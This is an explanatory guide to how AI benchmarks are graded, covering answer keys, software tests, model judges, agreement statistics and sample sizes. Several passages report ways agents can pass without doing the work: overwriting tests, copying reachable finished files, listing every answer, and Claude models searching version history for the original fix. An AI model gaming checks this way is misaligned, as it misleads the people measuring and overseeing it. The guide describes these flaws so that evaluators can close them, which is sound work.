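The international network says evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. Prompts and settings need to be the same only if the purpose of the evaluation requires it. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may adapt the prompt to that model, since a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about its potential.

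Adjusting the scaffold requires problems that do not count towards the final score. Otherwise, the evaluator may keep a prompt that just happened to do well on the scored problems. As a starting point, the network suggests using a handful of problems for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. With fifty workbooks, that would leave only 10 to 15 for the score. The network says the number of problems matters more than the percentages, so the evaluator would do better to write extra workbooks for tuning and keep all fifty for the final test.

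The two kinds of test can rank the models differently, and both results can be correct. Suppose Model A passes 30 workbooks in the simple scaffold and Model B passes 33, but in their developers' own products A passes 37 and B passes 34. A company that plans to build its own software around a model may care more about the first comparison, although the company's scaffold could favour either model. A company that will buy a finished product needs the second comparison. If the claim is about the models themselves, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing all of them in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

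### What to disclose

Whichever approach the evaluator takes, readers need to know which system produced the score. *CORE-Bench is solved* complains that most published results do not name the scaffold. A report should give:

- the model's exact version, the company that served it, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the scaffold and its version, with the prompts and tools, and any changes made for particular models
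- the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and both the guaranteed memory and the cut-off
- whether safeguards were on, and how many problems the model refused
- how many problems hit a software fault, and whether the evaluator reran, excluded or failed them

Missing problems can affect a score as much as the settings do. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The other 23 could account for up to 4.6 percentage points of a score on the full set. For agent tests, Anthropic suggests treating a lead of less than 3 points with scepticism until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

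## Grading by answer key or program

Even if the software delivers every answer intact, the grader can still grade it incorrectly. A deterministic grader is an answer key or a program that follows fixed rules, so it gives the same submission the same grade every time. It is cheap to run, and anyone can reproduce its grades. However, it also repeats its mistakes. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the mark.

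### Matching an answer to a key

The simplest grader passes an answer only if its text is identical to the key. "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" can all mean the same number, so the evaluator must list the accepted forms or convert every answer to one form before comparing. The prompt also needs to state which form to use. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer formats caused a 5.3% underestimate of performance.

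Some graders look for the key anywhere in the reply. This allows for extra words, but it also passes "not guilty" when the key is "guilty", and any reply that lists every possible answer. A few tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, had this weakness. The grader looked for text from the company's database, so an agent that copied out the whole database would pass. Zhu and colleagues found that this affected 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. They put the overestimate from listing answers at 40%, but that figure appears to include the 38% of airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Evaluators can prevent listing by asking for one final answer in a marked place and grading only that answer.

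For numbers, the evaluator can accept any answer x that is close enough to the key y:

|x − y| ≤ max(d, e|y|)

Here d is a fixed margin and e is a margin proportional to the key. The fixed margin matters when the key is at or near zero, where a proportional margin allows little or no error. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" needed a wider margin, but the margin also has to be smaller than the error that the problem is about. Suppose the correct total in a workbook is 12,400 and the planted error leaves out a last row worth 90. The faulty total, 12,310, is within 1% of the correct one, so if e is 1%, an agent that changes nothing passes.

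### Software tests

When the answer is code, the grader can run it, as SWE-bench's does. Scoring a SWE-bench submission by the share of tests it passes would be misleading, because an empty submission already passes the older tests, which Epoch AI calls "pass-to-pass". If 95 of 100 tests were pass-to-pass, an empty submission would score 95%.

Tests can reject right solutions by requiring details missing from the request, as the SWE-bench audits found. They can also accept wrong solutions if they cover too few cases. In KernelBench, the test of writing code for graphics processors, the grader runs the model's code and a reference version on random numbers, then compares the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader varied the values of the numbers but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so code that would fail on other shapes or layouts could pass. When they rechecked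 a published set of generated programs, they found that the grader had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The error could be larger or smaller for another model's programs.

The choice of test input values matters as well. A common function called ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always outputs zero will pass.

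Weak tests can also affect rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

Codeforces, a competitive programming website, finds weak tests by having expert testers write wrong solutions. The problem setter improves the tests until all of these solutions fail. Users can then submit inputs that break other people's solutions, and the site adds the successful inputs to its tests. The makers of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition problems, cited this process as a sign of quality. But according to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, they published a completely different set of tests, which some wrong solutions pass. The official leaderboard may use the Codeforces tests and so avoid this problem, but a developer who runs the public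 version could still get an inflated score.

A test program can also give different results for the same solution. If each of 20 tests has an independent 1% chance of failing for a reason unrelated to the solution, such as a slow connection, a correct solution will pass all 20 only about 82% of the time. Running the reference solution repeatedly will reveal these failures.

### Checking the final state

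When an agent books tickets or edits files, the grader compares the final state of the environment with the state a successful agent would leave. Zhu and colleagues recommend allowing for every state a successful agent could produce, and checking what should not have changed. In the workbook evaluation, the grader should examine every cell, because an agent might correct the March total but delete the April figures.

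The grader also has to check the result itself, because a sign of success can be misleading. In CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites, one kind of attack makes a database pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without having run. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%.

An agent can reach the correct final state without doing the work. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to find lost changes to a website in the project's version history and merge them into the current version. Gabor, who used Claude Opus 4.5 to audit the benchmark's tests, reports that the finished files were also in a folder that the agent could read. The tests checked only the contents of the files, so an agent could pass by copying the finished ones. The evaluator could move the folder out of the agent's reach or have the grader also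 inspect the version history.

### Rules to write down before the run

All these methods require the evaluator to make choices that affect the score. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the results may favour one model without meaning to.

| Method | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The accepted forms, where the answer must appear, and what happens if the reply contains several answers |
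| Numerical tolerance | The fixed and proportional margins, the units and the rounding |
| Software tests | Which tests must pass, the time limit, and whether the harness reruns a failed test |
| Final state | Every acceptable state, what must stay unchanged, and when the harness records the state |

Whatever the grading method, the rules should also cover partial credit, repeated attempts, refusals and crashes. Suppose Model A corrects 30 of the 50 workbooks, finds the faulty cell in six others without correcting it, and refuses three. Its score is 60% if only full corrections count and 66% if finding the cell earns half a mark. If the evaluator gives no partial credit and excludes the refusals from the total, the score is about 64%.

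Epoch AI's description of DeepSWE, the coding benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in one index, gives a clear scoring rule: each configuration runs the full set of tasks four times, and the score is the share of scored attempts that pass. Evaluators using such a rule also need to state which attempts they leave unscored, for example those in which the harness crashes before the model replies.

The harness should record refusals before the grader compares final states. A model that refuses leaves the workbook unchanged, so if the workbook had no errors, the grader would otherwise count the refusal as a pass.

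### How grader errors move a score

Let t be the share of answers that are really right, r the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The passes consist of the right answers that the grader doesn't reject and the wrong ones that it accepts, so the observed score s is:

s = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Rearranging gives the true pass rate:

t = (s − a)/(1 − r − a)

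If the observed score is 60%, r is 20% and a is 5%, the true rate is 0.55/0.75, or about 73%. With 1,500 graded answers, the counts would be:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 880 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |

A perfect model would score 80% with this grader, and a model that got everything wrong would score 5%. If the grader's error rates are the same for any two models, it shrinks the gap between their scores to three quarters of its true size but still ranks them correctly.

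A grader whose error rates differ between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose Model A gets 73% of the answers right but often writes totals in a format that the grader rejects, while Model B gets 68% right and uses the expected format. If the grader rejects 20% of A's right answers and 5% of B's, and accepts 5% of each model's wrong answers, A scores 60% and B scores 66%.

To estimate r and a, the evaluator needs to check a sample of both passes and failures by hand. The evaluator can easily divide by the wrong total. In the table, the grader rejected 220 right answers, which are 20% of the right answers, 37% of the failures and 15% of all the answers. The correct value of r is 20%. Someone who read only the failures would find 37%, and using that as r would give a true rate of about 94%.

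### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The same confusion affects a widely quoted May 2026 audit by Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models and created DeepSWE, one of the two benchmarks it audited. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. In VentureBeat's words, SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong implementations "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones "24% of the time". The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's own site gives 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro.

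The 24% and the 8.5% are probably shares of all the trials, although VentureBeat's wording suggests that they are shares of the right and wrong solutions respectively, like r and a in the formula. According to the written notes to Shi's *DeepSWE* (2026), a talk by one of Datacurve's engineers, the company's later technical report treats the audit result as disagreement between the grader and the judge. A disagreement rate normally counts every trial. If this one does, then out of 900 solutions, the grader rejected about 216 that the judge considered right and accepted about 77 that the judge considered wrong.

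The choice of denominator can make a large difference. Suppose the grader passed 40% of the trials. If 8.5% and 24% are shares of all trials, the judge passed 40 − 8.5 + 24, or 55.5%. The grader then rejected 43% of the solutions the judge considered right and accepted 19% of those the judge considered wrong. If 24% and 8.5% are instead r and a, the formula gives a true pass rate of only 47%.

On either reading, these are not true error rates, because the judge can also be wrong. The 900 trials come from only 30 tasks, so one task with a bad test can raise an error rate by up to 3.3 percentage points. Datacurve was also comparing a competitor's benchmark with its own. Still, OpenAI found a similar pattern in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks with faults that would mostly cause correct solutions to fail were much more common than tasks whose tests checked too little.

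### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A grader that follows its rules perfectly will still give wrong grades if the answer key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, uses a language model to compare each answer with the key, but improving that comparison would not fix any errors in the key.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, worked with independent experts and used its literature-search agent, Crow, to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

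The selection process helps explain the high error rate. Reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer. The benchmark also accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will seem to fail, so this filter raises the share of wrong keys, just as it raises the share of impossible problems.

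Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replied with lower estimates in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that presents the benchmark. They found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes a question disputed, so part of the difference from FutureHouse's 30% comes from the rule for settling disagreements. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, because some experts will disagree even with a correct key and a published paper can be wrong. But even if only half of the disputed answers were wrong, the share of questions affected would be far larger than the 2.2-point gap between o3 and o4-mini on this benchmark.

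Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and models. They confirmed 668 without changes and revised 1,143, though some revisions affected only the explanation. The other 689 remained uncertain. The revisions raised models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points on the text-only questions, and by about 30 to 40 points on the questions where the problem or answer had changed. These gains imply that the problem or answer had changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

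The corrections helped some models more than others. These are the scores on the questions where the problem or answer had changed:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. On all the text-only questions it stayed third, but Gemini's lead over it shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find faults and suggest repairs, which could favour the answers those models tend to give. However, human experts made the final decisions.

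Some of the corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that the hardware performs slightly different calculations for the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who measured a real system might prefer the original answer, so the question should specify whether it is about the theory or the hardware.

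### Testing the grader

In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Evaluators can reduce the risk of such misleading scores by blocking the agent's access to the answers and the grader, and by testing the grader on solutions known to be right or wrong.

Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, without completing any job, because it could overwrite the tests. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE runs the grader separately from the agent and removes the later project history, where an agent might find the original fix. Leaving that history in place can distort comparisons, because some models search it more than others. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix this way in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with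 about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Shi does not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes another precaution, blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the original code. The centre warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

For each problem, the grader should also fail an empty attempt and several near misses. For a workbook, these could include a file with the right total but a damaged cell elsewhere, and a file with the wrong month corrected. The evaluator should base the near misses on the instructions, because the reference solution may contain mistakes. Gabor found an example in a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about recognising internet addresses. The reference solution broke the instructions by accepting some addresses with leading zeros, and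 the tests included no such addresses, so an agent that made the same mistake would pass.

A language model can help find these gaps. In Gabor's audit, Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating for test coverage. Gabor judged two of them sound and lacked the expertise to check three. The other ten appeared to have faults.

Several correct solutions should also pass. The blind solvers who check a problem's clarity can supply some of them. In Shi's example of a fair test, a function must work both immediately and after a delay. The test calls it both ways and checks what happens, without requiring particular names for the code inside the function.

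If a grader passes all 60 correct solutions it is tested on, its false-reject rate is probably below 5%, since a grader that wrongly rejected 5% of correct solutions would pass all 60 only about 5% of the time. This holds only if the 60 solutions are as varied as those that models produce. Solutions from a single team may be too similar.

Evaluators will still find some grading errors after publication. Gabor proposes releasing small numbered updates to a benchmark and rerunning models only on the changed tasks. In a reply to Gabor's post, a benchmark maintainer objected that developers often withdraw old models and that frequent changes make results harder to compare over time. Evaluators can avoid part of this difficulty by saving every submission. If the instructions and environment haven't changed, they can apply the corrected grader to the old submissions without rerunning the models.

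## Grading by another model or by people

An answer key or a grading program works only if the evaluator can say in advance how to recognise a right answer. Suppose the workbook evaluation also asks the agent to write a short note telling the accounts department what was wrong and what it changed. A program can check that the note names the faulty cell, but not whether an accountant would understand the explanation. A person or another language model has to read the note and judge that.

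Many evaluations need a judge for only a small part of the grading. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, grades mainly with programs and uses a model judge for two subjective goals. *WebChoreArena* (2025), another web test, uses a judge on 24 of its 532 tasks. Its makers checked by hand the judge's 72 grades for three models on those tasks and agreed with 70.

### How a model judge works

The harness sends the judge model the problem, the answer and the grading instructions, often with a reference solution. *WebArena* (2023), which tests agents on copies of websites, instructs the judge to help a teacher grade a student. The judge decides whether the answer means the same as the reference and replies "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns a point.

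Longer answers usually need a rubric, which is a list of scored requirements. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with positive points for good content and negative points for errors. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of it for Japan. Their judge sees the conversation, the answer and one requirement at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that requirement. The score for a conversation is:

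score = (points for all the requirements met)/(highest possible positive points)

A rubric for the accounting note might give 3 points for naming the faulty cell, 5 for explaining the cause and 2 for stating the new total, and subtract 4 for claiming a change the agent did not make. A note that names the cell and explains the cause but makes a false claim would score (3 + 5 − 4)/10, or 40%.

A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one. Open Evals, the evaluation team at Hugging Face, says in its guidebook that such comparisons match human preferences better than scores do.

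### What to publish about the judge

Other people can repeat the grading only if the evaluator publishes:

- the judge model and its exact version, because a company can change the model behind a commercial service without notice
- the full prompt, including any example grades
- the rubric, with a record of every change and its effect on the results
- the settings, such as reasoning effort and how randomly the judge chooses its words
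- the number of judgements per answer and the way the evaluator combined them
- the rule for ties and for output that the harness cannot read

The rule for counting ties can noticeably change a model's win rate. Suppose Model A wins 20 of 50 comparisons, loses 15 and ties 15. Its win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 57% if the evaluator leaves ties out.

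*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) gives a clear rule for handling unreadable grades. Seven models wrote data science projects and graded them on a 26-item rubric. If a grade was unreadable or left out an item, the harness requested it again, up to nine times. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned an unusable grade in 49 of roughly 600 gradings, and retrying produced a usable grade in all 49. Another 51 gradings, across all the models, produced no grade because the project was too long for the grader to read. Counting these 51 as failures would have penalised the models that wrote the projects for a limitation of the grader.

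Scores from different judges are hard to compare even if the rubric stays the same. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, on requirements specific to one conversation but stricter on general ones. A single correction therefore could not make the two sets of scores comparable.

### Consistent grades can still be wrong

Grading is consistent if a grader gives the same answer the same grade twice, different graders agree with each other, and the same standard applies to every model and problem. An evaluation can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

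In Alexander's experiment, the same grader marked each final project three times, and the three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. The gap between graders was much larger. For a given writer's first projects, the most generous grader's average score was typically 28 points higher than the harshest grader's. The ranking was much more stable than the scores, since six of the seven graders mostly agreed on which projects were better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

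A judge may also apply its standard unevenly. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a model judge could replace a human reviewer, using one expert's grades as the reference. The judge passed on human-written solutions but failed on solutions from language models. An evaluator should therefore check a judge on the kind of answers it will grade.

A judge can meet all three conditions and still give the wrong grade if the rubric is wrong. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers from 18 models to the Japanese version of the conversation, and the judge failed all 54 on that requirement. After the researchers changed the requirement to Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same answers passed.

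Graders can also overlook the same faults every time. Alexander took a project that had scored well, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each version. Only one fault, replacing real data with simulated data, changed the score substantially.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for this. Suppose a model judge and an accountant each grade the same 50 notes:

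| | Accountant passes | Accountant fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 notes, or 80%. The judge passes 68% of the notes and the accountant passes 64%. If they gave out passes at those rates without reading the notes, both would pass a note 0.68 × 0.64 = 43.5% of the time, and both would fail it 0.32 × 0.36 = 11.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 55%, and kappa is:

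κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.56

The two graders achieved about 56% of the agreement possible beyond chance. The judge's accuracy isn't necessarily 56%, or even 80%, because the accountant may also be wrong.

Kappa depends on how often the graders pass answers. If two graders both pass 39 answers, both fail one, and each pass five that the other fails, they agree on 80% of the answers. But chance agreement is 79%, so kappa is only about 0.05. A report should therefore give the full table of the graders' pass and fail counts as well as kappa.

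The table also shows that, if the accountant is right, the judge accepted 6 of the 18 bad notes (33%) and rejected 4 of the 32 good ones (12.5%). These are the two error rates needed to correct a score. The errors partly cancel, so the judge's pass rate is only 4 percentage points too high. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, found similar cancellation. The judge's average score for whether answers stuck to the source documents was 1.67 out of 2 and the human average was 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40.

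A common scale calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only conventions. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports 79.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 between its judge and three experts, very close to the worked example. Whether these figures justify its conclusion that the judge "aligns well with human experts" depends on how well the experts agree with one another. In the worked example, a kappa of 0.56 would be good if two accountants reached only 0.60 with each other, but poor if they reached 0.90.

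*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a rule for deciding whether a model judge agrees closely enough with human graders. Three senior physicians graded answers to 159 problems without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. The judge was acceptable if its agreement score was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. A weakness of the second condition is that a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier for the judge to pass.

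With 50 notes, the 95% interval around 0.56 is roughly 0.31 to 0.80. Open Evals says that 50 examples can be enough to check a judge if they are representative and include difficult cases. A sample of that size can reveal a very bad judge but cannot distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

### Recent comparisons with people

Several evaluations have measured how often a judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers undesirable chatbot behaviour, and *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers automatically written literature surveys. *GDPval* (2025) and *MKA* (2026) test professional work. *GDPval* graders choose the best of two or more pieces of work, while *MKA* graders check facts, figures and required fields.

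| Evaluation | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 94.5% (kappa 0.82) | 87.0% and 89.5% (kappa 0.64 and 0.69) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| *DeepSurvey* | kappa 0.70 | kappa 0.65 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |

In each case the judge agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other. Agreement varied much more between evaluations, which suggests that it depends heavily on what the graders have to decide. *MKA* filtered its requirements to keep the factual and structural ones, so its high figures are weak evidence of how well graders would agree on style or usefulness.

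A model judge can be biased even when its grades differ little from those of human reviewers. The judge in *BLUEX v2* mostly erred by accepting answers that the reviewers rejected. The paper describes leniency as preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant to rank models. However, leniency can change the ranking if it favours some models.

Agreement can also vary widely within one evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested model judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual requirements ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The vote did no better than the best single judge, which reached 0.75, although Open Evals recommends such juries. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found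 that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

Hisada and colleagues tested their judge before using it to score models. Two physicians who had not written the case graded one model's answer to each of 77 conversations, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. Hisada and colleagues then compared nine judge configurations with the resulting 997 grades. They chose Qwen3.8-27B, which had a kappa of 0.70 and could run on their own computers. It matched the physicians about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did, so the most capable model is not always the best judge.

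Even this judge's score for a single conversation was off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check also used only one answer per conversation, so it cannot show that the judge was equally accurate for all 18 models.

### How much experts disagree

The two physicians in that study agreed on 75.6% of the requirements they both graded, with a kappa of 0.51. All nine judges scored higher than this on the study's main measure of agreement. This doesn't show that they grade better than physicians, because the study compared the judges with grades settled by a group but compared the physicians with each other. *MeditronFO* reports a fairer comparison on 29,511 HealthBench judgements, measuring both the judge and the physicians against individual physicians' grades. The judge scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672, where 1 is perfect.

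Legal experts can also disagree widely. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest scores reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's average score across all solutions was within 0.01 points of the reviewers', but its score on a typical solution differed from the reviewers' average for that solution by 10.8 points.

Models can agree with each other more than experts do without being more accurate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and three models grade 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The average kappa was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models. Most of the gap came from three answers on a point that the regulations did not settle. Without those answers, the two groups were about equally consistent. The examiners' disagreement may reflect real uncertainty that the models' grades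 did not show.

Asking experts to approve a model's grades is a weaker test than asking them to grade independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. But the scores they had given beforehand had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the automated scores, which is about how closely the experts agreed with each other.

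### Length, order and self-preference

Open Evals lists several biases of model judges, including a preference for long answers, for answers in a particular position, and for the judge's own writing. An evaluator can test for order bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge chooses the answer shown first both times, its choice depends on position and the evaluator can count the pair as a tie. To test for length bias, the evaluator can pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether their grades rise.

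A correlation between length and grades does not by itself show that a grader is biased toward length. Over three rounds of revision in Alexander's experiment, the median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 and the average score rose from 59% to 76%. The longer papers may have been better because the writers revised them in response to comments.

Alexander also found that models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than the other graders did, though the gap varied widely between models. Haiku 4.5 scored its own work 37 points higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher, while Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. Without Haiku's projects, the average would be 4 points. The models that favoured their own work also tended to score everyone's work generously, so some of the gap is general leniency.

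A judge model did not always grade generously when it shared a developer with the model being graded. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 are both Anthropic models, but Opus gave Haiku's first projects an average of 2%, while Haiku gave these projects of its own 54%. This is only one pair of models, and an evaluator can avoid possible same-developer bias by choosing a judge from a developer with no models in the test.

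Human graders have biases as well. Open Evals mentions first impressions, tone and agreement with the grader's own values. Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents favouritism based on the model's name, but it doesn't prevent these biases.

### WebArena's judge

Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a model judge without validating it, although they acknowledge in their detailed assessment of the benchmark that its makers tested the judge. The makers compared 40 of its grades with their own and agreed with 39. They also tested it on 900 dates and 900 durations in different formats, and it correctly identified every match and mismatch.

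The tests of WebArena's model judge were too easy. The judge made no mistakes on durations in those tests, but it never had to add any up. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, and the right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A", meaning that the task was impossible. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overestimates performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, but this includes faults in its text matching as well as in the judge.

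A small sample of ordinary answers can easily miss such cases. Even if the 40 grades were a random sample, one error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. As with a grading program, the evaluator should also test the judge on empty replies and near misses, and should add answers written to persuade the judge to pass them.

Later users of WebArena changed its grading in opposite directions. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a revised benchmark that replaced the model judge with a program that checks structured answers. The revision also repaired tasks and other checks, and *WebArena Verified* reports that these changes together reduced false rejects by about 11% for one agent. A WebArena score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the grading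 method.

### Broad judgement or tests

The main argument for broad judgement is that tests capture only the qualities that someone thought to check and could express as a rule. A note can contain every required fact and still confuse the accounts department. In *GDPval*, people who work in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and could consider anything that would matter in the job. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

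The main objections to grading by people or models are cost, drift and poor repeatability. Each comparison in *GDPval* took an expert more than an hour on average, so one comparison per task would take over 220 hours for its 220 public tasks. A model judge is cheaper, but an update can change its grading standard, and even the same version may grade the same answer differently. In a test with only fifty problems, a few inconsistent grades can noticeably change the score.

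Programs can also be more accurate than model judges when they can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people grade 120 completed computer tasks, then compared their verdicts with those of a program and a model judge using the same checklist. The program matched people on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The judge had to work from screenshots, while the program could read the application's files and settings. This comparison covers only qualities that fit on a checklist.

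Replacing a judge with a program can also change the task. ServiceNow had to specify output formats and reword requests so that a program could check the answers. That works for a request for a price or a date. But if the program accepted only fixed wording for the accounting note, the evaluation would no longer test whether the agent can explain an error clearly. The evaluator could instead have a program grade the workbook and a judge or accountants grade the note, then report the two scores separately.

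## Why fifty problems is a minimum and when it is too few

Even a perfect grader leaves chance error in a score. One rule of thumb for limiting it is that an evaluation needs at least fifty problems. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People use a score to predict performance on similar problems. A buyer who reads that Model A scored 60% expects it to correct about 60% of the buyer's own workbooks.
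2. The typical chance error in that prediction is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p and n problems, and the 95% margin on either side is about twice this.
3. With fewer than a few dozen problems, one lucky or unlucky result moves the score by several points, and the interval is too wide to tell a poor model from a good one. The usual formula for the interval also becomes unreliable.
4. With fifty problems, the margin is at most about 14 points. The score can then separate a model that passes half of such problems from one that passes nearly all of them.

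| Number of problems | Effect of one problem on the score | 95% margin for a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 31 points |
| 25 | 4 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 3 points |

The margin of error shrinks smoothly as the number of problems grows, so there is no sharp threshold at fifty. Halving the margin always takes four times as many problems. An evaluator who only needs to detect very large differences could argue for thirty, but measuring a pass rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385.

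The argument also holds only if the problems resemble a random draw from the ones the buyer cares about. If the evaluator picked workbooks that customers had complained about, the score may be a poor guide to ordinary workbooks, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The formula estimates the chance error from p(1 − p), where p is the observed score. If a model passes all of 20 problems, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

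A method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids both faults. For each possible true pass rate, it calculates how much scores would vary by chance, and it includes that rate in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

For Model A's 30 passes out of 50, this gives 46% to 72%, almost the same as the 46% to 74% from the usual formula. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%.

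Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true pass rates. With 100 problems, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, also fell short on small samples. Wilson's method and a Bayesian method that treats every pass rate as equally likely before seeing the results both came close to 95%.

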